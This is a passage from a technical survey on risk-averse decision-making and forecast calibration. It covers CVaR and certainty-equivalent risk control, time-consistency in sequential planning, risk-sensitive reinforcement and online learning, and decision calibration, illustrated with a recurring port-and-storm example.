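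Another approach is to set an upper limit on the loss from every action at once. Lu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Uncertainty Quantification for Risk Control in Earth System Spatiotemporal Foundation Models*, predict the loss from each action and add a margin based on how far such predictions fell short in past cases. With three actions and α = 10%, each margin must be large enough for about 96.7% of cases, so that all three limits hold together at least 90% of the time. The limit then holds at least that often for whichever action the port picks, though not necessarily within the cases where it picks a particular one. In tests on weather warnings, heatwave response and energy reserves, the limits held 90.2% of the time and 9.1% of events were missed, compared with 84.9% and 14.2% for a baseline that calibrated only the weather variables. The guarantee assumes exchangeable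 cases, which is doubtful here because Lu and colleagues split their data by date, but the limits still held about as often as intended.

### A reserve against the worst outcomes

Like VaR, a certificate also takes no account of how bad the result is when it fails. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, address this by replacing the quantile with a broader family of risk measures. For a loss L, an optimised certainty equivalent is

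min over t of { t + E[ρ(L − t)] }.

The number t is a reserve the agent sets aside in advance, and ρ is a convex, increasing function that penalises losses beyond it. A larger reserve adds to the total but reduces the penalty, and the formula gives the smallest possible total of the two. Lower values are better because the formula measures losses.

The choice of ρ determines the risk measure. Setting ρ(z) = max(z, 0)/α gives CVaR, and the formula is then the loss version of the one we used earlier to explain why CVaR needs a quantile beside it. Setting ρ(z) = z + βz², where β is now the weight on variance, gives the mean plus β times the variance. This ρ isn't increasing for large negative z, which is why the port refused a free lottery ticket under the mean-variance score. An exponential ρ ranks actions the same way as the port's exponential utility.

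To find the best policy for all cases together, Farzaneh and Simeone first fix t. The problem then splits into a separate choice for each x, where the best action minimises the expected value of ρ(loss − t) given x. They then search for the best t, a single number shared by all cases.

Choosing by CVaR separately for each forecast can give a poor CVaR over all days, and a shared reserve avoids this. Suppose half of the port's days have a 1% storm forecast and half have a 10% forecast, with α = 20%. Taken separately, full operation has the best CVaR on the 1% days and closure has the best on the 10% days. Under this policy, the worst fifth of all days contains a few losses of 40 and otherwise results of 0, so it averages −1. If losses are instead measured as the shortfall from the best possible result of 10, the best shared reserve is 4. This reserve leads to reduced operation on both kinds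 of day, and the worst fifth of days then averages 2.15.

CVaR also leads back to prediction sets. Write L for the loss when the port takes the best action for reserve t, and suppose that losses vary continuously. If the port raises t by a small amount d, the reserve costs d more. On days when L is above t, the excess shrinks by d, so the expected penalty falls by d × Pr(L > t)/α. Small changes in the action have no first-order effect, because the action was already the best one for t. At the best reserve the two effects must cancel, which gives

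Pr(L > t) = α.

The outcomes that keep the loss at or below the reserve therefore form a prediction set with coverage 1 − α. RAC chooses the action with the smallest maximum loss inside such a set, while the CVaR policy minimises the expected excess over the reserve outside it. The reserve is also a valid limit on the loss in RAC's sense, but RAC can achieve a lower average limit by varying it from case to case.

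### Certifying the reserve

With an imperfect model, Farzaneh and Simeone calculate a policy for each reserve on a finite list and then check these policies on n calibration cases. For each reserve t, they calculate

t + average penalty + B × √(ln(m/δ)/(2n)),

where m is the number of reserves on the list and B is the largest possible penalty. The last term is a safety margin for sampling error. They choose the reserve with the lowest total, and if this total is at most a target ε, they certify that the policy's CVaR is at most ε. The certificate is wrong with probability at most δ over the draw of the calibration cases, however bad the model is. If every total is above ε, the method certifies nothing. The proof assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the distribution in which the policy will be used, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

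The method was tested on a base station with eight antennas that aims a radio beam at a phone. The loss was the fraction of the best possible data rate lost to poor aim. In the first test, the estimated direction was off by 3 degrees to one side or the other, and α was 30%. When the more likely side had a probability below 70%, both the VaR policy and the CVaR policy aimed near the middle. At 70%, the VaR policy switched abruptly to the more likely side, because the other side's probability had fallen to α and no longer affected the VaR. The CVaR policy shifted its aim gradually.

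The second test simulated radio signals in a model of Munich by ray tracing, with errors of 6 metres in the phone's location. Both methods used 12,000 calibration cases, and the target was a CVaR of at most 0.25 at the 20% level, with 95% confidence. RAC, which served as the VaR method, missed the target in 53.4% of 500 trials, and the new method never missed it. RAC isn't designed to control CVaR, so its failures show only that a quantile guarantee doesn't ensure a limit on CVaR. Each trial used new test signals but the same calibration data, so the results don't measure how often the certificate would be wrong if the whole procedure were repeated.

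The safety margin may partly explain the perfect record. With losses between 0 and 1 and α = 20%, the penalty can reach 5, which makes the margin about 0.08 for the 30 reserves in the test, or a third of the target. The port's loss can reach 50, so B is 250, and with the same settings the port would need about 200,000 days of records to reduce the margin to 1. A sharper bound that accounted for how rarely large penalties occur could reduce that number.

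## Why caution at each step need not be caution overall

An agent that makes several decisions in a row usually cares about their total result. It can apply a risk measure once to the distribution of that total, an approach researchers call static risk, or it can reapply the measure at every step to the outcomes still possible. The second method can leave the agent with a worse tail in the total result, even though it looks at least as careful.

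### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose a coin toss pays 100 on heads. On tails, an agent chooses between 0 for certain and a gamble that pays 10 or costs 4 with equal chances. The agent maximises CVaR at 50%, the average payoff over the worse half of outcomes.

| Plan after tails | CVaR on arrival | CVaR from the start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Gamble | −4 | 3 | 51.5 |

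When the agent reaches the choice, the worse half of the gamble is the loss of 4, so it takes 0. From the start of the game, the worse half of all outcomes is everything that follows tails. If the agent gambles, those outcomes are 10 and −4, which average 3, compared with 0 if it doesn't. Being cautious at each step therefore lowers both the CVaR for the whole game and the average.

The tails branch is already the worse half of the outcomes, so only its average matters when judged from the start. An agent that applies CVaR again after reaching that branch acts only on the worse half of it, which is the worst quarter of all outcomes.

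*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes an agent as time-consistent if it later carries out the choices it expected to make. The agent in the example is not time-consistent, because it would plan to gamble and then take the sure 0.

An agent that maximises an average doesn't have this problem. The overall average is a weighted average of the branch averages, so the best choice on reaching a branch is also the best choice from the start. An agent with a curved utility function also avoids the problem if it applies the function to its total, including what it has already collected, as the Kelly rule does with wealth.

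The gap can become large over many steps. If the port maximises each day's CVaR at 20%, it closes on every day with a 10% storm forecast and earns nothing over 100 such days. If storms are independent and it runs a reduced service every day instead, the worst fifth of its 100-day totals averages about 400, compared with about 280 for full operation. These figures matter only if the port can survive the losses along the way. Whether a long run is a reason to drop risk aversion altogether is a separate dispute.

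### Carrying a running budget

The formula that links CVaR to VaR also works for the total. Once the agent fixes a threshold v, it only has to minimise the expected shortfall of the total below v. It can do this by working backwards from the last decision, provided it keeps track of how far its running total is from v. In the coin game, v = 10 is one of the best thresholds. After tails, the sure 0 leaves a shortfall of 10, while the gamble leaves a shortfall of 0 or 14, which averages 7, so the agent gambles as it planned.

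*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) credits this method to Bäuerle and Ott, who proved in 2011 that the agent needs to know only the current situation and the running budget.

The budget makes planning harder because it is a continuous number, and the agent needs a policy for every value. It also means two agents in the same situation may have to act differently because of what happened to them earlier. After good luck, large losses can stop affecting the objective. If the coin game continued after heads, the agent could lose up to 90 of its 100 without lowering its CVaR measured from the start. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and proposes choosing the one with the highest expected value.

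### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure removes the need for the budget. The agent starts at the last decision, replaces each uncertain result with its CVaR, and treats that number as a guaranteed payoff when it evaluates the step before. Its later choices match its plan because it took those choices into account when making the plan. But the final number is not the CVaR of the total. In the coin game, the nested score is −4 for the gamble and 0 for the safe plan, so the agent plans from the start to take the safe option.

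Nesting can make an agent extremely cautious. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent with α = 10% can accept a certain loss of 4 or continue. If it continues, it gains 2 with a probability of 90%. Otherwise it reaches further stages, where it can lose 5 only if three more events happen, each with a 10% chance. The overall probability of losing 5 is therefore one in 10,000. But at each stage, the worst tenth of outcomes is the path towards that loss, so the nested score for continuing is −5. The agent takes the certain loss of 4, although it could continue with a CVaR of almost 0 for the whole problem.

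Gagne and Dayan also compared the approaches in a simulated grid. The agent starts in the top left corner. It gains 3 if it leaves on the right, loses 2 if it leaves on the left, and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Any move may push it down a row, and moves to the right do so twice as often. At α = 18%, the three agents behaved as follows:

- The agent that maximised CVaR from the start headed right in every cell, even in the bottom row, where a newcomer with the same α would have quit.
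- The agent that reapplied CVaR at every step set off to the right but turned back after slipping down a row.
- The nested agent quit immediately.

At much higher or lower levels of α, the three behaved more alike. Gagne and Dayan calculated the first policy with a method from 2015 that adjusts α after each step instead of carrying a budget. Muni and colleagues report that Hau and colleagues (2023) and Godbout and Durand (2025) later showed that this kind of method doesn't always find the best policy.

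The right approach depends on what the agent cares about. A port that answers to its owners once a year should consider the annual total, and should accept that a bad spring can justify a risk in the autumn. If a regulator will close the port after any bad month, it makes sense to set a fresh limit each month instead. Nesting is easier to justify by its convenience than by either of these aims.

### Why a learned return distribution can mislead

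In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Distributional methods estimate the whole distribution of the return, the total reward still to come, for each action in each situation. Picking the action whose return distribution has the highest CVaR seems a natural way to make an agent that uses these methods cautious.

This can fail because the distribution for an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose the agent may decline the coin game and take a sure 2. It starts out gambling after tails, so it learns that playing has a CVaR of 3, and it plays. After tails, it compares −4 for gambling with 0 for the safe option, and switches to the safe option. This changes the distribution for playing. Once the agent relearns it, playing has a CVaR of 0, so the agent declines and takes the 2. Each change looked like an improvement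 at the point where the agent made it, but together they lowered the CVaR from 3 to 2.

When an agent optimises the average outcome, a better later choice can only raise the value of earlier steps, so repeated improvements lead towards the best policy. They may not do so when the agent optimises CVaR. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik that these distributional methods learn a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested risk. Gagne and Dayan's example with the remote loss of 5 shows how this can happen. An agent that reapplies CVaR at every step continues at the start, unlike the nested agent, and then avoids a risk that the static plan would take.

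Most recent algorithms use the budget again. Muni and colleagues report that Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) learn a return distribution for each combination of situation and running budget, an approach that handles static CVaR and many other objectives. Kim and Min (2026) instead learn a tail value and a tail probability, but their method only covers problems with a fixed number of steps. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2026) propose another distributional method, but the agent still gets no learning signal until the end.

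Muni and colleagues address that delay. In the 2011 formulation, the agent receives nothing until the final shortfall, which makes it hard to learn which earlier step was responsible. Also, if a program searches only among bounded value functions, the equations' only solution is zero everywhere, which gives no guidance on how to act.

Their remedy is to reward the agent at each step for reducing the gap between its running total and the threshold. With a threshold of 10 in the coin game, heads closes the gap and earns a reward of 10, while tails earns 0. The gamble then earns 10 or −4, an average of 3, and the sure option earns 0. These rewards add up to the original objective plus a constant, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent learns something at every step. The algorithm can also update every budget on its grid after each observed step, so a single run gives policies for all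 levels of α.

Muni and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that paid 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and took a longer, safer route. The result concerns a small grid, and the guarantee weakens for rare disasters. The error bound is

γ/((1 − γ)α) × grid spacing,

where the discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. With γ = 0.95 and α = 5%, the bound is 380 times the spacing, so the budget grid has to be very fine before the worst-case guarantee means much.

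Another approach adjusts the policy directly. The agent runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst share α, and changes its policy to improve their returns. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this procedure can miss good strategies. In their maze, a short path to the goal has a 20% chance of a guard who imposes an average penalty of 32, while a longer path has no guard and a better CVaR. But the worst 5% of episodes are those in which the agent meets the guard or never reaches the goal, so the algorithm discards the episodes in which the agent reaches the goal by the longer path.

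Greenberg and colleagues start training with α at 100%, lower it gradually, and sample more episodes with difficult conditions. Their method learned the longer path, which the standard method failed to learn. It requires some control over the training conditions, which a simulator provides but a real port doesn't. Muni and colleagues add that most methods of this type ignore the running budget, so even successful training may not reach the best static CVaR.

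### No vanishing regret for risk-adjusted returns

A port that best-responds to calibrated forecasts eventually earns on average at least as much as its best constant action would have, whatever the weather. *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning* (Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman, 2006) examines whether an investor can get a similar guarantee for two risk-adjusted scores. One is the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by its standard deviation. The other is the mean minus the standard deviation, which the paper calls mean-variance by convention.

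They proved that no online algorithm can do this against an adversary who picks the returns, even with only two stocks. An earlier version of the paper gives a simple sequence for the Sharpe ratio, with three equally long periods.

| Stock | Return in period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Sharpe ratio after period 2 | Sharpe ratio after period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.5 | 1.94 |
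| B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 5% | 10 | 1.24 |

The investor can divide money between the stocks and wants a Sharpe ratio close to the better stock's both after period 2 and at the end. Nobody can earn more than 1% in period 2, so if the investor's average return after that period is at least 1.2%, its standard deviation is at least 0.2%. The Sharpe ratio is then at most 6, compared with 10 for stock B. If the average is below 1.2%, the jump to 5% in period 3 adds so much variation that the final ratio is at most about 1.38, or 71% of stock A's. Even-Dar and colleagues note that knowing all the returns in advance doesn't help.

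An investor who only wants a high average can switch to the better stock at any time and earn the same as that stock from then on. With a risk-adjusted score, past returns still count towards the standard deviation, so switching carries a penalty that holders of the better stock avoid. Even-Dar and colleagues give an example where the score is the mean minus the standard deviation. One stock returns 2 or 0 at random in the first half and 1 in the second, while another always returns 0.25. An investor who holds the steady stock first and then switches scores 0.25, while the first stock typically scores about 0.29. Holding more of the first stock early on would lower the investor's score at the halfway point. The gap of about 0.04 doesn't shrink as the sequence gets longer.

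Several weaker aims remain reachable. An existing algorithm called Prod achieves a trade-off between mean and variance that is comparable to the best stock's, though with different weights on the two sides. For returns between −10% and 10%, Even-Dar and colleagues prove that in the long run

1.11 × mean − 0.466 × variance (algorithm) ≥ 0.91 × mean − 0.533 × variance (any stock).

If the variances are negligible, the algorithm's mean return could still be 18% below the stock's.

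Regret does vanish if the penalty covers only short-term swings. Even-Dar and colleagues penalise the squared distance of each return from the average of the last few periods, where the number of periods must grow more slowly than √T. The penalty for a switch then disappears after a while. On six years of S&P 500 data, they found that this algorithm beat the traditional ones on both risk-adjusted scores and on final wealth. This result is encouraging but covers only one market over one period.

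Replacing the adversary with independent draws from fixed distributions also helps. *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling* (Shah, Khurshid and Ghatak, 2025) studies an agent that sees only the reward of the option it chose. For normally distributed rewards, total regret over n rounds grows only as log n, and no reasonable algorithm can improve on that order. The paper's version of the Sharpe ratio divides the mean by the variance plus a constant, instead of the standard deviation.

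*Decision Variance in Online Learning* (2018) gives a similar logarithmic rate for the mean-variance score when the distributions stay fixed as the number of rounds grows. But for the worst-case distributions, the regret of both algorithms it analyses grows linearly with the number of rounds. Switching between options with different means adds variance that neither option has on its own.

An agent facing an adversary can also limit the risk that comes from its own randomisation. Christianson, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms*, consider a skier who can rent by the day or buy, without knowing how long the season will last. A fixed rule can guarantee a cost of at most twice the best cost in hindsight, and choosing the buying date at random can lower the guarantee for the average cost to about 1.58 times. If the skier cares about the CVaR of the cost, the best guarantee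 lies between the two and approaches 2 as α shrinks. In a second problem, where the agent must choose when to accept one of a series of prices, randomising stops helping once α is 50% or less.

### Planning with a calibrated model of the world

All of these planning methods need probabilities for what happens after each action. An agent often learns these probabilities from experience, as part of a world model. It then plans by simulating sequences of actions inside the model, so errors in the model affect the plan. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simple correction. After each round, the agent trains its model on part of the data and uses the rest to learn a second function, which adjusts the model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. It plans with the adjusted model and repeats the cycle.

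They prove that, in a problem with finitely many states, the value of a policy under calibrated dynamics equals its true value. This extends the theorem about averages from single decisions to sequences of them, provided the model is calibrated over the states the policy visits.

However, forecasts that are calibrated at each step can still give the wrong tail for the total. Suppose the port gets a 10% forecast on each of 100 days, but storms hit on 5% of days in half the years and 15% in the other half. The daily forecasts are calibrated over all years, but the 20% CVaR of the 100-day total from full operation is less than 80, compared with about 280 when storms are independent. A port that plans for the tail of a total therefore needs a calibrated distribution for whole sequences.

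The main planning test used sales records for the 100 best-selling items at a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A neural network trained on data from January 2014 to May 2016 predicted demand for the next five days. The planner simulated 5,000 random sequences of orders, picked the one with the highest expected reward, and placed the first order in that sequence. Each wasted unit and each unit of unmet demand carried a penalty of 1. The table gives the results for June to August 2016, averaged over ten trials.

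| Planner | Units wasted | Unmet demand | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 7,466 | 9,327 | −16,793 |
| Uncalibrated model | 3,148 | 17,358 | −20,506 |
| Stock 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | −25,516 |

Malik and colleagues report a 14% improvement from calibration, although the rewards in the table imply 18%. The uncalibrated planner wasted less but ran out much more often, even though both errors carried the same penalty. Recalibration moved the orders closer to the right balance between waste and shortages.

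In a standard simulation of a running robot, the calibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, with half the samples used by the previous leading method. It also compared well on two other control tasks. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can work just as well if it ranks the actions correctly. They also acknowledge that exact recalibration becomes intractable when a model predicts many interdependent quantities.

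Later work has focused on a problem that recalibration on past data can't fix. Rigter explains that when an agent has only a fixed dataset, planning tends to favour actions the data don't cover, because the model may wrongly predict high rewards for them. This can happen even if the model is calibrated on every recorded case. One of Rigter's algorithms therefore trains the model to make pessimistic predictions about unfamiliar actions. Another has the agent maximise a risk measure, so that it avoids actions whose results the model can't predict well. Both methods deliberately give up accurate average predictions for unfamiliar actions so that the plan is less likely to rely on the model's mistakes.

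## What to do when the forecast is only partly calibrated

Rigter's agents act pessimistically because their model may be wrong, which is a different reason for caution from disliking bad outcomes. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves "ambiguity". A longer record can reduce ambiguity, but it doesn't make a known 10% chance of losing 40 any less risky.

A forecaster can express ambiguity with an imprecise forecast, which gives a range of probabilities such as 5–15%. A common rule, formalised by Gilboa and Schmeidler in 1989, picks the action with the highest expected utility under its worst probability in the range. The worst probability for both full and reduced operation is 15%. Reduced operation is the best action at that probability, so the port runs a reduced service. The max-min rule for prediction sets would close the port if the set included a storm.

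### Why many outcomes put full calibration out of reach

If the only outcomes are storm and no storm, and the forecaster rounds to the nearest 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts to check. With three outcomes there are 66, and with ten there are 92,378. Collecting 100 days of data for each of those 92,378 forecasts would take about 25,000 years. The rounding also has to get finer as the number of outcomes grows, or the total rounding error in each forecast grows too.

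Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, explain that certifying full calibration takes more data as the number of distinct forecasts grows, and that this number can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Machine-learning researchers therefore often settle for weaker standards such as confidence calibration, which only checks the probability of the most likely outcome. Suppose a forecaster announces 80% for calm, 15% for a gale and 5% for a hurricane. Confidence calibration requires calm weather on 80% of such days, but the other 20% could all be hurricanes, so it isn't enough for a port that loses far more in a hurricane than in a gale. Zhao and colleagues prove that confidence calibration is exactly what an agent needs if the agent either names an outcome or says "I don't know", and loses 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed smaller amount for declining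 to answer.

### Decision calibration

A forecaster can instead aim to be right about the differences that affect someone's decisions. Forecasts are decision calibrated for the port if, for every action a,

E[(Y − f(X)) × 1{BR(f(X)) = a}] = 0.

The last factor is 1 on days when a is the best response and 0 on other days. On the days when full operation is the best response, the average forecast must therefore match the share of days with storms. The same holds for the other two actions, so the port needs only three checks, no matter how many different forecasts it receives.

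Suppose the forecaster announces storm probabilities of 2%, 8%, 15% and 35% equally often. The port runs at full capacity when the forecast is 2% or 8%, and runs a reduced service when it is 15% or 35%. Decision calibration requires storms on 5% of the full-capacity days and 25% of the reduced-service days. It allows storms to be more common after a forecast of 2% than after one of 8%, because the port runs at full capacity in both cases.

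Zhao and colleagues define the condition for a whole class of agents. The average loss calculated from the forecasts must equal the actual average loss for each agent in the class, under each policy that would be a best response for some agent in the class. This guarantees that an agent who best-responds knows its average loss in advance and can't lower it by acting as if it had the loss function of another agent in the class.

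They also show that each agent can turn such forecasts into fully calibrated ones without changing its actions. The port would replace each forecast with the average of all forecasts that lead to the same action, so 2% and 8% become 5%, while 15% and 35% become 25%. A user with different switching points would group the forecasts differently.

The recalibration algorithm works for all agents with at most K actions. It searches for the division of forecasts among K actions with the largest average errors, shifts the forecasts in each group to remove those errors, and repeats. It stops within O(K/ε²) rounds, where ε is the tolerated error, and the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. The corrections don't increase the forecasts' squared error, apart from sampling error.

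However, the search can take too much computation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp divisions between actions with smooth ones so they can search by gradient descent.

They tested this version on HAM10000, a set of skin images in seven diagnostic categories. With the original classifier, a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment generally had a much higher loss than the forecasts implied. After recalibration, the actual and implied losses almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, about five rounds of correction reduced the gap, but the average loss fell only slightly. The method also helped on ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 categories, but the benefit was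 smaller, and it needed more rounds and was more prone to overfitting.

### Forecasting for agents nobody knows in advance

Kleinberg and colleagues introduced U-calibration in 2023 for forecasters who don't know who will use their forecasts. It requires that every agent with bounded utility that best-responds to the forecasts does about as well, over a long record, as it would have done with its best fixed action.

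Comparison with fixed actions can miss mistakes that the agent could easily correct. Suppose the forecast is 5% on half of the days and 60% on the other half. The 60% forecasts are accurate, but storms occur on 15% of the days with a 5% forecast. If the port runs at full capacity at 5% and closes at 60%, it averages 1.25 a day. This beats the best fixed action, a reduced service every day, which averages 0.75. But the port would average 1.95 if it ran a reduced service on the 5% days and still closed on the others.

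The 0.7 difference is the port's swap regret, the most it could gain by replacing each action with another every time it takes that action. If the forecasts are decision calibrated, the port has no swap regret, because each action is a best response to the actual storm frequency on the days the port takes it. Some forecasts give every downstream agent low swap regret, including agents the forecaster doesn't know. But *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that guaranteeing zero swap regret in every decision problem requires full calibration.

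| Condition | What can't improve a best-responding agent's average utility |
|---|---|
| U-calibration | Taking one fixed action every day |
| No swap regret | Replacing one action with another wherever the agent takes it |
| Decision calibration | The same replacements, and the agent also knows its average utility in advance |
| Full calibration | Any other policy based on the forecast |

When calibration errors are small, most agents still lose little by acting on the forecast. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) measures miscalibration by the largest average loss it can cause any one agent whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The standard measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies, and it overstates this loss. A gap hurts an agent only if it contains a switching point, a probability at which the agent's best action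 changes, and an agent with bounded payoffs can't have a lot at stake at many switching points at once.

### The best policy in the worst case

All these conditions assume that the agent best-responds. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) instead study how the agent should act given whatever calibration the forecaster has.

They describe partial calibration by a list of tests. Each test is a function h that gives every forecast a weight, and the forecaster passes if

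E[h(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))] = 0.

A test that gives every forecast a weight of 1 checks whether the forecasts are right on average. One of the port's three decision-calibration tests gives a weight of 1 on full-operation days and 0 on all other days. A forecaster who passes every possible test is fully calibrated.

The agent then considers every belief consistent with the tests. A belief q assigns to each forecast v a possible true frequency q(v), and it is consistent if

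E[h(f(X)) × (q(f(X)) − f(X))] = 0

for every test h on the list. The agent chooses the policy whose average utility is highest under the worst consistent belief. Without any tests every belief is consistent, and the port closes every day. If the forecaster passes every test, the only consistent belief is the forecast itself, and the port best-responds.

Suppose the port gets a storm forecast of 5% on half of all days and 25% on the other half, and knows only that the forecasts are right on average. Storms then hit 15% of all days, but the port doesn't know how many fall on the 5% days and how many on the 25% days. If it trusts the forecasts, it runs at full capacity on the 5% days and offers a reduced service on the 25% days. In the worst case, storms hit 30% of the 5% days and none of the 25% days.

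| Policy | If the forecasts are true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecasts | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Reduced operation every day | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Reduced operation earns 3.9 however the storms are split among the groups, because it loses the same amount in every storm. No policy can guarantee more, since storms might hit 15% of the days in each group, and then the port could do no better than 3.9.

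Kiyani and colleagues prove that the worst-case policy always has this form. Write val(p) for the expected utility of the best response to probability p. For tests h₁ to hₖ, there are weights λ₁ to λₖ such that the worst belief at forecast v is a p that minimises

val(p) + p × (λ₁h₁(v) + … + λₖhₖ(v)),

and the agent best-responds to this p instead of v. They call it an adversarially tilted forecast.

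The weights set the penalty for an imaginary opponent who raises the storm probability where the port would suffer most. The example has one test, with a weight of 14. The expression val(p) + 14p equals 6 for every p between 1/9 and 3/7, the range in which reduced operation is best, and is higher everywhere else. A p of 15% lies in this range and satisfies the test if it applies on all days, so both the 5% and the 25% forecast are tilted to 15%.

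Guarding against wrong probabilities can make the port less careful on some days. Many forecasters correct their forecasts in bins, so that the average forecast in each bin matches the observed frequency. Kiyani and colleagues show that an agent should then best-respond to the bin's average. Suppose half the forecasts in a bin are 6% and half are 14%. The average is 10%, so the port runs at full capacity even on the 14% days, when it would otherwise cut back. This policy guarantees an average of 5 a day. Acting on each forecast separately would average about 5.5 if the forecasts were right, but only 3 in the worst case, when all the storms fall on the 6% days.

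### Why decision calibration restores trust

If the forecasts of 5% and 25% also pass the decision-calibration tests, the port can trust them again. Storms must then hit 5% of the full-operation days and 25% of the reduced-service days, so the port is guaranteed to average 5.0. With only two forecasts, passing these tests is equivalent to full calibration. But the same guarantee holds for the forecasts of 2%, 8%, 15% and 35%, even though the tests don't determine how often storms follow each individual forecast.

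The general proof by Kiyani and colleagues first shows that best-responding achieves its predicted average utility under every belief consistent with the tests. This holds because that average depends only on how often each outcome occurs on the days when the agent takes each action, and the tests fix those frequencies. The proof then shows that no other policy can guarantee more, because one consistent belief is that all the forecasts are true, and best-responding is optimal under that belief.

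The main text describes the tilt as disappearing, so that the worst belief equals the forecast. The proof gives a slightly different worst belief, which replaces each forecast with the average of the forecasts that lead to the same action. For example, forecasts of 2% and 8% might both become 5%. Both beliefs lead to the same best response, so the policy doesn't change.

The result still holds under further tests, so one forecaster can serve several agents by passing all of their tests. Each agent can then best-respond without extra caution.

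The port doesn't need all three of its tests. Closing earns 0 whatever the weather, so errors on the closed days can't change what the port earns by best-responding. Kiyani and colleagues originally called decision calibration a "minimal" threshold for trust, but they call it "tractable" in the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. "Tractable" seems more accurate, since the port can do without one of the tests.

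Full calibration still gives a stronger guarantee than passing the port's tests. Suppose all the 15% days are calm, while storms hit half of the 35% days. The forecasts still pass the tests, because storms hit 25% of the reduced-service days. A port that knew this would run at full capacity on the 15% days and close on the 35% days, averaging 6.25 over all days instead of 5.0. The theorem only implies that the port can't be sure of such a gain when all it knows is that the forecasts pass the tests.

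Small failures of the tests cause small losses. Suppose the left-hand side of each decision-calibration equation can differ from zero by up to ε. Each unit of storm probability lowers the port's expected utility by 50 at full operation and by 14 at reduced operation, so its average utility from best-responding can fall short of the forecast utility by at most (50 + 14)ε = 64ε. With ε = 0.01, the port is guaranteed an average of at least 4.36.

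The analysis assumes that expected utility is linear in the quantity the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces a storm probability, the port can use its exponential utility function. The theorem doesn't cover a port that maximises CVaR, because CVaR isn't linear in the probabilities.

### What ordinary training guarantees

An agent that can't ask for decision calibration may still get some calibration for free. Many regression models have a linear last layer, and engineers train them to minimise squared error. When training has converged, the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts in the sense that

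E[f(X) × (Y − f(X))] = 0.

Kiyani and colleagues call this self-orthogonality. It is the test with h(v) = v, which gives high forecasts more weight than low ones.

On its own, this test can leave the port with very little protection. If forecasts of 5% and 25% are made on equally many days, the test requires only that the storm frequency on the 5% days plus five times the frequency on the 25% days equals 1.3. The forecasts could therefore pass even if storms hit on every 5% day and on 6% of the 25% days. A port that trusted them would then lose about 17 a day.

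The worst-case calculation raises the 5% forecast to about 43% and lowers the 25% forecast to about 17%. At 43%, the port is indifferent between reduced operation and closure, and it has to randomise between them to get the best guarantee. It closes on four in five of the days with a 5% forecast and runs a reduced service on all other days. This guarantees an average of 1.78, compared with the 5.0 it would earn by trusting the forecasts if they were true.

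Most such models also have an intercept in the last layer, so training also makes their forecasts right on average. In this example, the two conditions together would determine both storm frequencies, so the port could trust the forecasts. An agent should therefore use every condition it can justify before settling for a cautious policy.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the policy for h(v) = v with small neural networks on two datasets. In one, the agent chose how much capacity to provide for a bike-sharing scheme, with multipliers of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. In the other, it chose how much to invest based on predicted house values in California. Utility was 0.9 times the multiplier times the outcome, minus a cost that rose with the multiplier. They measured average utility on real test data and on outcomes altered to hurt one policy or the other as much as the test allowed.

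| Test outcomes | Bikes: trusting | Bikes: worst-case policy | Houses: trusting | Houses: worst-case policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Altered against the worst-case policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Altered against trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The cautious policy lowered utility by about 2% on the unaltered bike data and 4% on the unaltered housing data. When the outcomes were altered to be worst for an agent who trusted the forecasts, it raised utility by about 5% and 7%, respectively. These results agree with the theory, but they don't show how often such unfavourable changes happen in practice. The housing test was also simpler than it looks, because the agent had only two useful choices. With the stated costs, the largest investment is never the best action, even at the highest possible house value.

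### When the size of the error is known

Sometimes an agent knows roughly how large the calibration errors are but not their direction. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) studies this case for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. With calibrated forecasts, the doctor should treat when the predicted risk is above a threshold t. Rothblum and Yona look for the threshold that minimises the largest possible regret when each forecast may differ from the true frequency by up to α.

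For t below one half and α below one half, the answer is:

- keep t if it is at least α
- use 2t − α if t is between α/2 and α
- treat everyone if t is below α/2.

The rule is symmetrical near 1, where the doctor may end up treating no one.

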